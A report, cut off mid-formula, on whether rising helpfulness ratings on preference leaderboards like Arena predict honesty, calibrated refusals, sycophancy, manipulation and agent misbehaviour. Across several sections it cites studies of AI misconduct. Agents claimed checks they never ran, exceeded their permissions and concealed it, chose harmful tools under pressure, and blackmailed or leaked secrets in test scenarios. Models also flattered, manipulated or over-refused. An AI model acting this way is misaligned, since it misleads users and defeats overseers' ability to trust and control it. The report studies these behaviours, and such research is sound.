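# Do gains on AI helpfulness leaderboards predict honesty, safe refusals and other safety-relevant dispositions?

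## Preference leaderboards and safety-relevant dispositions

A preference leaderboard ranks language models using pairwise judgements. Someone picks the better of two answers to the same request, and a statistical model turns many such picks into a single rating for each language model. The best-known example is Arena, a public website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena and took its present name in January 2026. AI companies widely cite their Arena positions, and by Arena's own count the site had more than 10 million monthly users in June 2026.

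A rating mostly measures how helpful people find a model's answers. Safety-relevant dispositions are separate tendencies, such as lying, flattering or manipulating people, giving help the model should refuse, and breaking rules to finish a task. If higher-rated models did these things less often, buyers could judge safety from a ranking that already covers hundreds of models. If higher-rated models did them more often, competition for ratings would be making models worse in ways that don't show up in the ranking. Ratings and these tendencies may also be unrelated.

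### One battle, from prompt to vote

A visitor to Arena types a request, and the platform shows answers from two models side by side, labelled "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before choosing one of four options, which *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists as A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. The models' names appear only after the vote. The site draws a new pair for the next prompt, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026). Visitors can also choose two named models to compare, but Arena's *FAQ* states that only votes on anonymous models count towards the ranking. Developers also enter pre-release versions under codenames, and a score becomes public only if the company later releases that version.

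Arena computes ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two models' scores determines the odds that one beats the other. It can also adjust the ratings for answer length and formatting (style control). On 22 November 2026, its text leaderboard listed 427 models, based on 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, 7 more than Gemini 4 Argon. A 7-point lead corresponds to winning about 51% of the battles between the two, excluding ties.

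Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they ask voters only which answer is better, because a consistent rubric is hard to set for so many different people. Some voters may reward correctness and others a friendly tone, and the votes don't record which. In their data, which ran to January 2024, conversations averaged 1.3 turns, and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 3% of requests as unsafe. Most comparisons therefore reveal little about how a model handles a dangerous request.

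*Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 135,634 votes from April to July 2025. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming. More than 1,000 were bare greetings such as "hi there", and voters still picked a winner in 79% of those, though such choices are close to noise. Overall, 27.5% of votes were ties or "both bad". Ratings are also purely relative, so if every model flattered its users to the same degree, none would lose points for it.

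### Leaderboards where a model votes

Human votes are slow and expensive to collect, so several leaderboards use an LLM judge, a language model that compares or grades answers in a person's place. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions in eight categories such as writing, maths and roleplay. OpenAI's GPT-4 either compares two answers or gives a single answer a mark out of ten. The researchers checked GPT-4's judgments against about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students. With ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with a human 85% of the time, and two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, both figures dropped to around two thirds. The researchers acknowledge that their paper "largely neglects safety".

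AlpacaEval compares each model with a fixed baseline, which was GPT-4 Turbo as of Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024). Both models answer 805 instructions. A judge built on GPT-4 Turbo estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the average of these probabilities is the model's win rate. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, the 2024 paper, introduces a corrected version that estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. Across 38 models, the corrected ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.98 with Arena's, where 1 means an identical order and 0 no relation.

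Arena-Hard takes its questions from Chatbot Arena. LMSYS, the research group that ran Arena, described the method in *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024). The test has 500 difficult prompts, and GPT-4 compares each answer with one from another version of GPT-4, according to *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024). The judge writes its own answer before analysing the two being compared (*JudgeBench*, 2024). *WildBench* (2024) also takes its tasks from real users, and favours requests that have several constraints and cannot be answered superficially.

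The makers of these tests tend to measure success by agreement with human voters. Dubois and colleagues call Arena a "silver standard" and add that internet users may focus more on surface features than on factuality. A judge that closely matches human choices will also miss what humans overlook. It may also add its own faults. Arena reported in September 2026 that LLM judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do.

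### Training on the same judgements

In preference training, developers start with a model that can already follow instructions and have people or an LLM judge compare pairs of its answers. They use these comparisons to train a reward model, which scores an answer to a given request and is trained to give the preferred answer in each pair a higher score. The main model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the main model to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. When the judgements come from people, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers use a reward model because training needs far more judgements than people could supply. Some methods skip the reward model and train the main model directly on the pairs.

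The same kind of data can be used to rank models on a leaderboard and to train a reward model, which scores individual answers. Arena's *AutoEval Scores* describes a reward model that the company trained on millions of its users' votes and now uses to generate votes on new models before enough human votes arrive. In a test on models released after April 2026, the reward model's ranking had a correlation above 0.98 with the ranking from live votes. A developer with a similar reward model could train against it directly and expect their model's leaderboard rating to rise.

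Arena tells voters in *How It Works* that it shares some of their feedback with model developers. In October 2026 it reported that training the image generator FLUX.2-dev on 5 million Arena votes, together with rewards for meeting explicit criteria, had raised the model to second place on its text-to-image leaderboard. This result is for images, but the mechanism is the same for text.

Meta's Llama 4 is the best-known case of a language model whose leaderboard version differed from the public one. In April 2025, LMArena said the version on its leaderboard was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It then added the publicly downloadable version as a separate entry. Any comparison of ratings with safety scores therefore has to use the same version of a model for both.

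### Five dispositions

A disposition is what a model tends to do in a given kind of situation, as distinct from what it is able to do. For example, a model that can write a convincing lie may never tell one, while a less capable model may cheat habitually. *Investigating models for misalignment*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), also distinguishes tests of what models can do from tests of whether they will misbehave when they get the chance. The second kind is much harder to build, partly because models may recognise a test and behave differently in it.

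A model is honest if it does not assert what it represents as false. In October 2026, Arena compared 27 models over 90,000 real agent sessions for its Alignment Index. Among other failures, it found models claiming to have performed checks that they had not. This is dishonest if the model has a record of what it did and reports something else. A model that gives the wrong year for a treaty because it learned the wrong year is inaccurate but not dishonest.

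Refusal calibration covers two opposite errors. Harmful compliance is giving useful help with a request the model should refuse, such as one for a nerve agent recipe. A model could avoid this error entirely by refusing every request, but it would then be useless. Over-refusal is declining a harmless request, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a Linux process.

Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of the truth or the user's interests. For example, a user shares a business plan in which costs exceed revenue every year, and the model calls it brilliant.

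Manipulation is influencing people in ways that bypass their judgement, such as guilt, false urgency or misleading framing. For example, a companion chatbot manipulates a user who says "I have to go to bed" if it replies that it will feel abandoned. Unlike the user in the business-plan case, this user hears something unwelcome.

Goal-directed misbehaviour is breaking instructions, permissions or rules to complete a task or reach another goal. It mostly concerns agents, which are models that act through software tools over many steps. For example, an agent told to free disk space might delete files it had no permission to touch. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, an online catalogue, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its remit and took steps to conceal something, so goal-directed misbehaviour and dishonesty often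 occur together.

Some evidence suggests that good dispositions tend to occur together. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, from honesty to scheming, and found that one general factor accounted for a substantial part of the variation. Much of the variation still lies outside that factor, and the study doesn't establish whether the factor is related to leaderboard ratings.

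### Reasons to expect a link, a conflict or neither

Gains on helpfulness leaderboards could predict safety-relevant dispositions for several reasons. Voters dislike lies and pointless refusals, and if they catch a model lying they will vote for the other one. Developers also often train for helpfulness and safety together. In 2021 researchers at Anthropic proposed that an assistant should be "helpful, honest and harmless", and later work often pursued these aims within one training process. A developer that is good at one of them may well be good at the others. Zheng and colleagues thought that their method of using a language model as a judge would extend to honesty and harmlessness with a change to the judge's prompt. Greater general capability could also raise both a model's rating and its safety score without either affecting the other.

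The argument for a conflict also starts with the voter. Voters can only penalize lies they notice, and checking claims takes time. When Arena added a factuality ranking in July 2026, it gave the example of a long answer full of facts that looks comprehensive and wins the vote but contains errors. People also enjoy flattery, and someone who asks for something dangerous may well prefer getting it to being refused. In agents, trying to be useful can itself cause unsafe behaviour. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) describes agents that put perceived usefulness and task completion ahead of safety constraints, and reports that this is widespread among mainstream models.

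It is also quite possible that votes provide very little evidence either way. Jung and colleagues, summarising earlier research, write that preference-based evaluation favours perceived helpfulness and only weakly constrains honesty and safety. A short chat gives a model no files to delete, for example, so voters can't see whether it would delete them. A behaviour that voters never see cannot affect their votes, so any correlation between that behaviour and the rating must have another cause.

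These arguments do not apply equally to all five dispositions. They suggest that higher-rated models should over-refuse less and perhaps be more sycophantic, and that a chat rating should give almost no direct information about how an agent behaves with access to a file system. These are guesses based on the mechanism, and the measurements may contradict them.

### What "predict" can mean

Someone choosing between today's models wants to know whether the higher-rated ones are safer. A correlation across a leaderboard is the right evidence for that, whatever the cause. Someone following a company's releases wants to know whether a new model that is rated higher than its predecessor is also safer. Someone deciding how to train a model has a causal question, which is whether training for higher ratings affects safety. The cleanest evidence for that is an experiment that compares the behaviour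 of a model trained on preferences with that of an otherwise identical copy.

Comparing different models can give a different answer from tracking one company's models over time, as Arena's factuality data show. (Factuality is accuracy, not honesty, but the same reasoning applies.) Across models, Arena found only a weak positive correlation between preference and factuality, and called the two "largely orthogonal". Over time, preference scores rose at nearly every company, but only OpenAI's factuality improved steadily. At SpaceXAI, the two moved in opposite directions for a while. The Grok 4.1 series was much less factual than Grok 4, yet Grok 4.1 ranked 69th on Arena's text leaderboard in November 2026, while Grok 4 ranked 160th. This does not establish that training for votes made Grok less accurate, since successive models usually differ in many ways besides their preference training.

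The reverse can happen too. Suppose that training on votes makes every model more sycophantic, and that the companies with the highest ratings also spend the most on removing sycophancy afterwards. Higher-rated models would then be no more sycophantic than lower-rated ones, or even less so, although training on votes had made each of them worse.

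## What wins votes and raises a rating

### From votes to a rating

The Bradley–Terry model turns the gap between two ratings into an expected share of wins. On Arena's scale, if model A's rating is *d* points higher than model B's, then:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

If the ratings are equal, *d* is 0 and each model should win half the time. If A leads by 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, so A should win 1/1.56 of the battles, or 64%. A 35-point lead gives 55%, a 200-point lead 76% and a 400-point lead 91%. These percentages exclude ties.

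Arena calculates ratings with a logistic regression, described in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). Each battle becomes one row of data, with +1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right, 0 for every other model, and a record of which side won. The regression finds the ratings that make the actual results most probable. A win over a strong opponent therefore counts for more than a win over a weak one, and two models can be compared even if they have never faced each other. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, A is rated 200 points above C and should beat it 76% of the time.

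All this assumes that a single number can measure a model's strength. A model that is excellent at code but dull in conversation gets one overall rating, which depends on how many voters ask about code. Earlier answers in a conversation can also affect ratings. Arena (2025) found that about 30% of votes in its spring and summer data came from follow-up questions, where two new models had to continue from an earlier answer. Counting those votes lowered the score of every Gemini model and raised that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Gemini models did better when the earlier answer also came from a Gemini model.

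Ratings are only relative, so Arena keeps the scale steady by fixing one old model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114 points. According to Arena, the average rating of the top five text models has risen from a little over 1,000 in May 2023 to nearly 1,500. The rating formula implies that recent leaders would win well over 90% of their battles against the leaders of 2023.

### Small gaps at the top

Today's top models are much closer together. On 22 November 2026, the first and fifteenth models on Arena's text board had 1,527 and 1,493 points. With that 34-point lead, the first should win about 55% of battles between them. The fifth model was 14 points ahead of the fifteenth and should win about 52% of their battles. Differences become obvious to voters further down the board. Granite 4.1 8B, a small model with 1,305 points, should lose to the leader 78% of the time.

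Many of the small gaps are also within the margin of error. LLM Reference's copy of Arena's figures for 22 October 2026 puts GPT-6.1 Sol in 27th place with 1,479.9 points, 37 behind the leader. The model's 95% confidence interval runs from 1,472.6 to 1,487.3 and overlaps with that of the model in 13th place. For this reason Arena now publishes a "rank spread" for each model, the best and worst places its confidence interval allows. The spread can be very wide when a model has few votes. In December 2025, a Baidu model with 179 votes was first in one of Arena's text rankings, which had only 52,096 votes in total, and its rank spread was 1 to 38.

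A model can therefore climb ten places near the top by winning two or three more battles in every hundred, or by luck.

### Length, formatting and style control

Longer answers tend to win. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that the data company runs in its own chat application. An answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) longer than the other answer, and 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. Users also preferred richer formatting and answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suspects that people took the wait as a sign of careful thought, but says an unmeasured factor could explain the pattern.

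Style control tries to separate these effects from the rest of a model's strength by adding terms to the regression:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …)

Here β_A and β_B are the two models' strengths before Arena converts them to its points scale, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. Each *z* measures how the two answers differ in one feature, such as length, and its γ measures how much that feature affects the vote. The regression estimates the strengths and the γs together. If a model wins mainly by writing more, the length term accounts for those wins and the model's estimated strength is lower.

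LMSYS calculates each *z* by dividing the difference between the answers by their total, then normalizing the result. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens therefore count as nearly equal in length, and answers of 20 and 40 tokens as very different. The 2024 version used four features, with these coefficients:

- length: 0.249
- lists: 0.031
- headers: 0.024
- bold text: 0.019

If "normalizing" has its usual meaning, one unit of *z* is one standard deviation. Between two equally strong models, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would then win 56% of the time, which is equivalent to a lead of about 43 rating points. That is more than the gap between first and fifteenth place on the November 2026 board. The same advantage in headers or bold text would raise the win rate by less than one percentage point. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists was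 higher, at 0.111. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so that coefficient included some of the effect of length.

The adjustment moved GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th in the 2024 ranking and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. A version of ChatGPT stayed first. A year later, on Scale AI's own leaderboard, controlling for length, formatting and loading time moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth.

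None of this establishes how much length itself wins votes, because nobody assigned the lengths at random. LMSYS gives the example of an answer that includes its reasoning, which makes it longer and may also make it better. Adjusting a rating for length can therefore remove credit for real quality as well as for padding. LMSYS planned randomized trials to test the effect of length.

Arena has since used the same technique on other biases. In May 2026 it began counting votes from some ordinary chats that it turns into battles partway through. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage when the earlier part of the chat came from the same company. Arena added a term to correct for each bias. It also filters votes, for example by dropping most copies of very common prompts and removing conversations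 in which a visitor tries to make a model reveal its name.

Arena's default text ranking now uses style control, and the company also publishes a version without it. A study comparing ratings with safety scores could get different results from the two versions.

### What style control leaves in

In April 2025 Arena tested whether tone wins votes by having a Gemini model sort answers into five categories, from very negative to very positive, and by counting emojis. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost more often than they won against every other tone except negative. Even very negative answers beat them 54% of the time, which Arena attributes to requests such as "Roast me". When Arena added tone and emojis to the style features it controls for, Grok 3 fell in the ranking and Claude 3.7, which writes more plainly, rose.

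This study has the same weakness as the one on length, since cheerful answers may also be better answers. Arena said it would add the tone adjustment to every category, but the leaderboard history it later released has versions only with and without ordinary style control.

The adjustment also doesn't account for confidence. Suppose two models give the same wrong date in sentences of equal length, but one says it is unsure. The four style terms are the same for both answers, so if voters prefer the one that sounds certain, the whole benefit goes into that model's strength score. The same is true of flattery, where it wins votes. LMSYS mentioned that a regression could include words typical of refusals, but its published version did not. If voters dislike refusals, models that refuse more will have lower ratings, whether or not they were right to refuse.

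Factual errors may lose a model fewer votes than one would expect. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji created deliberately flawed answers and had crowd workers, experts and language models compare them. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical errors. Adjusting ratings for style can reduce the penalty for short answers, but it can't correct for false statements that voters miss.

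### What LLM judges reward

LLM judges could in principle do better, since they don't get tired and can follow written criteria. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) examined whether the judges of the time did. Researchers were claiming success for many new preference-training methods because LLM judges preferred the resulting models. Feuer's team assembled SOS-Bench, a large collection of existing tests with definite right answers, and checked whether the models that judges preferred also did better on it.

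*Style Outweighs Substance* reports that LLM judges' preferences did not correlate with concrete measures of safety, world knowledge and instruction following. The judges put style ahead of factual accuracy and safety, even though their instructions did not tell them to. This result bears more directly on safety than anything in the style-control studies, because it compares preferences with separate safety tests. But the judges date from 2024, and current ones are far more capable and may weigh these qualities differently. The result also can't be applied to human votes without further evidence.

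### Picking the best of many variants

A company can also raise its rating by submitting several models and publishing only the highest score. If it enters 50 identical copies of a model under different codenames, their measured ratings will differ slightly because of chance in who votes and on what. The highest will probably be higher than the model's true rating.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that several large companies had tested many private variants on Chatbot Arena and could leave the weaker scores unpublished. Meta had tested 27 private variants in a single month before it released Llama 4. The study covered about 2 million battles and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025.

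The researchers also found that large companies received much more of Arena's data. They estimated that Google had received 19.2% of it and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable weights had received 29.7% between them. To test how much this data helps, they trained models on mixtures containing different amounts of it. Increasing the share of Arena data from zero to 70% raised the win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%. They also found that Arena had stopped showing 205 of the 243 models to voters but had officially listed only 47 as retired. Because ratings depend on chains of comparisons between models, retiring many models can make the remaining ratings less reliable.

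Arena disputed much of this. It said that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could use it, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. Many of the paper's researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the leaderboard. Arena also pointed out that the Arena-Hard experiment used an LLM judge and no human votes. It calculated that a company choosing the best of many variants would gain only about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and that this gain would disappear as new votes came in after release. Arena said that the paper's chart implying gains of over 100 points was a simulation, and that the size of those gains depended on a variance the researchers had chosen arbitrarily.

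Arena's figure of 11 points is plausible. In late October 2026, a model with 4,403 votes had a margin of error of ±9.4 points, or a standard error of about 4.8. The highest-rated of 50 identical variants would on average be rated 2.25 standard errors too high, or about 11 points. On the November 2026 board, 11 points separated tenth place from fourth.

But a company's variants usually differ. If some are friendlier, wordier or more willing to comply than others, choosing the one with the most votes also selects for whatever those voters liked, and collecting new votes will not remove that advantage. Arena considers this good because it helps developers find their best models, which is fair if "best" means the model that people prefer. But developers can therefore select for votes even without training on them, which matters to anyone assessing honesty or manipulation.

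Both sides have a point about openness. The LMSYS (2024) policy stated that developers could test unreleased models anonymously, get the results privately and receive up to 20% of the votes as samples. But after the criticism, Arena promised that a future version would "explicitly state" that developers may test several variants, so the earlier wording evidently left this unclear. Both also have commercial interests. Cohere competes with the companies it criticized, and Arena earns money by selling evaluations to AI developers.

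Arena has since changed its rules. In September 2025 it began marking a score as "preliminary" if the model had been tested anonymously before release, until enough new votes arrive. Arena's policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, also provides for a public list of retired models. A company that openly previews a model on Arena before launch must confirm in writing that the released model will be the same, and Arena removes the model if it differs. But companies can still test several variants privately and keep the results to themselves. Singh and colleagues had wanted Arena to publish every score and limit private variants, for example to three at a time per company.

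### Llama 4 Maverick

In the spring of 2025, Meta entered a customized version of Llama 4 Maverick in Arena under the name "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". In a statement Willison quotes, LMArena wrote that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". LMArena published more than 2,000 battle results and promised to tighten its rules.

Later data allow a rough estimate of how much the customization helped. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which introduces the company's open-source ranking software, includes a simple ranking from its July 2025 data. The experimental version came ninth, between Grok 3 Preview and Gemini 2.5 Flash. On the November 2026 board, those two models were 158th and 161st, and the version of Maverick that Meta released was 260th. The experimental version would probably have ranked about 100 places above the released one on that board.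 Some of that difference may come from style control, which the July ranking did not use and the November board does.

The experimental version also fell in the ranking when Arena adjusted for tone and emojis, so its style was probably part of its appeal. The episode is evidence that a developer can greatly change a model's rating by customizing it, but nobody in it compared the two versions on honesty, refusals or any other safety-relevant disposition.

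### What a rating can contain

If a company's new model is rated 30 points higher than its predecessor, it should win about 54 of every 100 battles against the older model that don't end in a tie, four more than an equally rated model would.

Those four wins might come from correct answers, especially in programming, where a visitor can run the code to check it. They might also come from completeness, if the new model answers a part of the question that the old one skipped, from presentation, or from agreeing with users who are wrong. Some might be due to selection, if the company tested many variants and published the one whose score benefited most from luck.

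These ways of winning votes have very different implications for safety. A model that makes fewer programming errors may be no more honest, and one that gained votes by agreeing with people has become more sycophantic. If a model gained votes by refusing less often, the implications depend on whether the requests it used to refuse were harmless. Comparing Arena's rankings with and without style control gives some idea of how much of a gain comes from length and formatting, but neither ranking separates correctness from agreeableness.

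## Correlations across models and what confounds them

To test whether ratings predict safety, a researcher can take a set of models, look up each one's rating, run a safety test on each, and check whether the two orders agree. The usual measure is the Spearman correlation. With *n* models and no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between a model's place by rating and its place by safety.

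*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) directly compared models' Arena ratings with their tendency to choose harmful tools. It gave agents tasks that either of two tools could complete, and warned them not to use one because of the harm it would do. The safe tool kept returning errors while the researchers added pressure, such as a deadline or a shortage of resources. The Pearson correlation between a model's Arena rating and its tendency to choose the harmful tool was only about 0.10, calculated from the scores themselves rather than their ranks. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had led Scale AI's leaderboard before style control, chose the harmful tool most often, with a score of 79% under pressure.

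A raw correlation between helpfulness ratings and safety is hard to interpret. Two opposite effects can cancel out and leave it near zero. A large correlation can also come from a confounder that affects both rating and safety, the most obvious being capability.

### How *Safetywashing* measured capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) checked whether common safety benchmarks mostly measure general capability. If they do, a company can train a larger model and advertise the higher scores as progress on safety, which is what the title refers to. The paper counts Arena and MT-Bench among the safety benchmarks because AI companies often describe matching human preferences as "alignment".

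Their method has three steps:

1. They made a table with a row for each of 26 open-weight chat models and a column for each of 12 capability tests, such as MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and GSM8K (school maths problems). They rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
2. They calculated the table's first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the columns that spreads the models out most. Each model's weighted sum is its capability score. This one number captured 70.8% of the variation in the table. Scores ran from −7.56 for the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.
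3. They calculated the Spearman correlation between the capability scores and each safety benchmark, after reversing any benchmark on which a lower score was safer.

Because of that reversal, a negative correlation always means that more capable models did worse on safety. These are some of the results for chat models, which the paper gives as percentages (62.1% is a ρ of 0.621):

| Benchmark | A higher score means | Correlation with capability |
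|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | an LLM judge likes the answers more | 78.7% |
| Arena | voters like the answers more | 62.1% |
| AlpacaEval | an LLM judge likes the answers more | 59.9% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | the model falls for fewer common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Sycophancy | the model repeats the user's preferred answer less | −66.8% |
| MACHIAVELLI, power | the model seeks less power in text adventure games | −46.1% |
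| HarmBench, plain requests | the model gives less harmful help | −18.2% |
| HarmBench, human-written jailbreaks | the model gives less harmful help when tricked | −31.4% |

The more capable chat models of 2024 had higher ratings, but they were also more sycophantic and sought more power in the MACHIAVELLI games. The correlation with power-seeking matters less than its size suggests, because the models' scores in those games differed little.

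Arena ratings behaved much like another capability test. The 12 capability tests had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another, only slightly more than Arena's 0.621 with the capability score. Arena's correlation with the computing power used in training was almost the same, at 0.615. But a correlation of 0.62 accounts for only about 38% of the variation in the models' ranks, so much of a model's rating depends on other factors. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reports a similar correlation in more recent data from English-language Arena battles. Across 106 models, the average judged score of a model's answers had a correlation of 0.66 with a benchmark index.

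Ren and colleagues also tested 27 base models, which have had no preference training or any other training as assistants. The sycophancy correlation was almost the same, at −65.6%, so preference training can't be the only reason more capable models were more sycophantic on this test.

### Taking capability out

*Safetywashing* does not report a correlation between Arena ratings and sycophancy. But its figures make it possible to calculate what capability alone would produce. If rating and non-sycophancy are related only because both depend on capability, the expected correlation between them is the product of their correlations with capability:

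0.62 × (−0.67) ≈ −0.42

A correlation of −0.42 is what we would expect if voters rewarded only capability and more capable models happened to flatter more, so it does not show that voters reward flattery. The same calculation for TruthfulQA gives 0.62 × 0.81 ≈ +0.50, so ratings would seem to predict truthfulness even if no voter checked a fact.

This is an illustration, not a finding. Ren and colleagues calculated the Arena correlation using only models listed on Arena, so the two correlations come from somewhat different sets of models. Both are also imprecise. Even with all 26 models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.62 would run from about 0.3 to 0.8.

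Partial correlation measures what is left after removing the effect of capability. With R for rating, S for safety and C for capability, the formula is

ρ(R,S | C) = (ρ_RS − ρ_RC × ρ_SC) / √[(1 − ρ_RC²)(1 − ρ_SC²)]

The top line subtracts the correlation that capability alone would produce, and the bottom line rescales the result so that it stays between −1 and +1. With the figures for sycophancy, the bottom line is about 0.58, and three possible raw correlations would give very different conclusions:

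- A raw correlation of −0.42 gives a partial correlation of 0. Among equally capable models, rating says nothing about sycophancy.
- A raw correlation of −0.60 gives −0.32. Among equally capable models, the higher-rated ones are more sycophantic.
- A raw correlation of 0 gives +0.71. Among equally capable models, the higher-rated ones are much less sycophantic.

The last case is the most surprising, because a researcher who looked only at the raw number would report no relationship at all.

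*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses a nearly equivalent procedure. It converts all three measures to ranks, uses the capability ranks to predict each of the other two, and correlates the prediction errors. The paper does not study ratings, but its agent-safety results show that an association can remain after adjusting for capability. Two tests of harmful compliance, AgentHarm and a set of jailbreak prompts, had a partial correlation of +0.72 across 19 models.

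The adjustment accounts only for the skills that the capability score measures. Wang and colleagues based their score on MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and warn that these measure static knowledge, not tool use or planning. If voters reward a skill that the score misses, that skill can still create a correlation between rating and safety after the adjustment.

A safety benchmark's scoring method can also make its results depend on capability. AgentHarm scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. R-Judge asks models to label records of agent behaviour as safe or unsafe. Its headline score had a correlation of +0.76 with MMLU, but the share of safe records that a model labelled correctly had a correlation of only +0.16.

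The raw correlation is enough for someone choosing between today's models, but partial correlation is useful for checking whether a rating adds any information beyond a capability test.

### Release dates and safety work

Newer models tend to have higher ratings. If developers also improved their safety training over the years, ratings and safety would be correlated across old and new models even if voters didn't care about safety. Comparing only models released within a few months of each other reduces this problem but leaves fewer models to compare.

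Critics of *Safetywashing* have raised a similar objection. More capable models tend to come out later and may have had more safety work, so a correlation between capability and safety partly reflects what developers have done so far. Different training methods could change that correlation, and a researcher could lower it by including more models that had received special safety training.

The researchers largely accept this. They reply that a correlation does not establish causation, depends on which models and capability tests one chooses, and may not hold for more capable models or new safety techniques. They see their method as a practical first step towards working out which safety problems will remain as models improve, and think it works best on models trained in similar ways. In the paper, they recommend reassessing the correlations regularly as training methods change.

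Their own data support the critics' point. The correlation between capability and resistance to human-written jailbreaks was −79.2% among base models and −31.4% among chat models. Chat training appears to have weakened the tendency of more capable models to give more harmful help.

Wang and colleagues also found a different correlation when they added models. In their first 21, more capable models were more likely to choose to blackmail someone or leak secrets in fictional scenarios, and the correlation between capability and safety was −0.44. In the 19 they added later, the correlation was +0.07. The samples are too small to establish that the underlying relationship changed, but a correlation from 2024 is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

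### Developers

*Libra-Leaderboard* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested 26 models from 14 organisations on 57 safety datasets and found that models from the same organisation had more similar results than models from different ones. The paper suggests that training data may matter more for safety than other factors, but models from the same company often share methods and policies on what to refuse as well as data.

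Clustering by developer is uneven. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared how models reason about strategic choices. Anthropic's models clustered tightly, while each OpenAI model was closer to the average of another company's models than to OpenAI's own. *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (2026) describes the earlier evidence for such clustering as "narrow".

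Differences between developers can hide what happens within each one. Here is a made-up example with three developers and nine models:

| Developer | Model | Rating | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A1 | 1300 | 60 |
| A | A2 | 1320 | 55 |
| A | A3 | 1340 | 50 |
| B | B1 | 1380 | 75 |
| B | B2 | 1400 | 70 |
| B | B3 | 1420 | 65 |
| C | C1 | 1460 | 90 |
| C | C2 | 1480 | 85 |
| C | C3 | 1500 | 80 |

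Across all nine models, Σd² is 24 and the correlation is 1 − 144/720 = +0.80. But within each developer it is −1, because every rise in rating comes with a fall in safety. The overall correlation is positive only because developer C does better than B on both rating and safety, and B does better than A. A customer choosing among all nine would generally get a safer model by picking a highly rated one, but a customer who upgrades from C1 to C3 would get a less safe one.

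Six of the developers in the study by Wang and colleagues had at least four models each. Within these companies, the correlation between capability and safety was positive for some and negative for others. It averaged −0.14 for avoiding blackmail and leaks, and +0.26 for resisting jailbreaks. After the adjustment for capability, differences between developers accounted for roughly a third of the remaining variation on the first test and more than half on the second. So a model's developer can be a better predictor of its safety than its capability is, at least on these tests.

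### Open and closed models

Closed models tend to do better on safety tests than open models, whose weights can be downloaded. Li and colleagues found this in 2024. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, closed models averaged 4.05 out of 5 and open ones 3.41, and the nine lowest-scoring models were all open. Since the best closed models are also usually more capable and higher rated, combining the two groups can produce a positive correlation between rating and safety even if neither group shows one on its own.

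Openness itself is probably not the cause. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, came seventh of 24 in *Pressure Reveals Character*, ahead of closed models from Google and xAI. The study suggests that large companies invest more in safety training, and that open models may face pressure to be less restrictive.

*Safetywashing* leaves out closed models, mainly because some of its tests need access to a model's internal probabilities. This avoids the confounder, but it also means the paper's correlations may not hold for closed models, which include most of the best-known ones. When Ren and colleagues added GPT-4o to their capability ranking, it was clearly ahead of every open model.

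### Narrow ranges

Correlations shrink when the models are nearly equal. If ρ is the correlation across a whole leaderboard, and *u* is the spread of ratings among the top models divided by the spread among all models, the expected correlation among the top models is roughly

ρu / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²u²)

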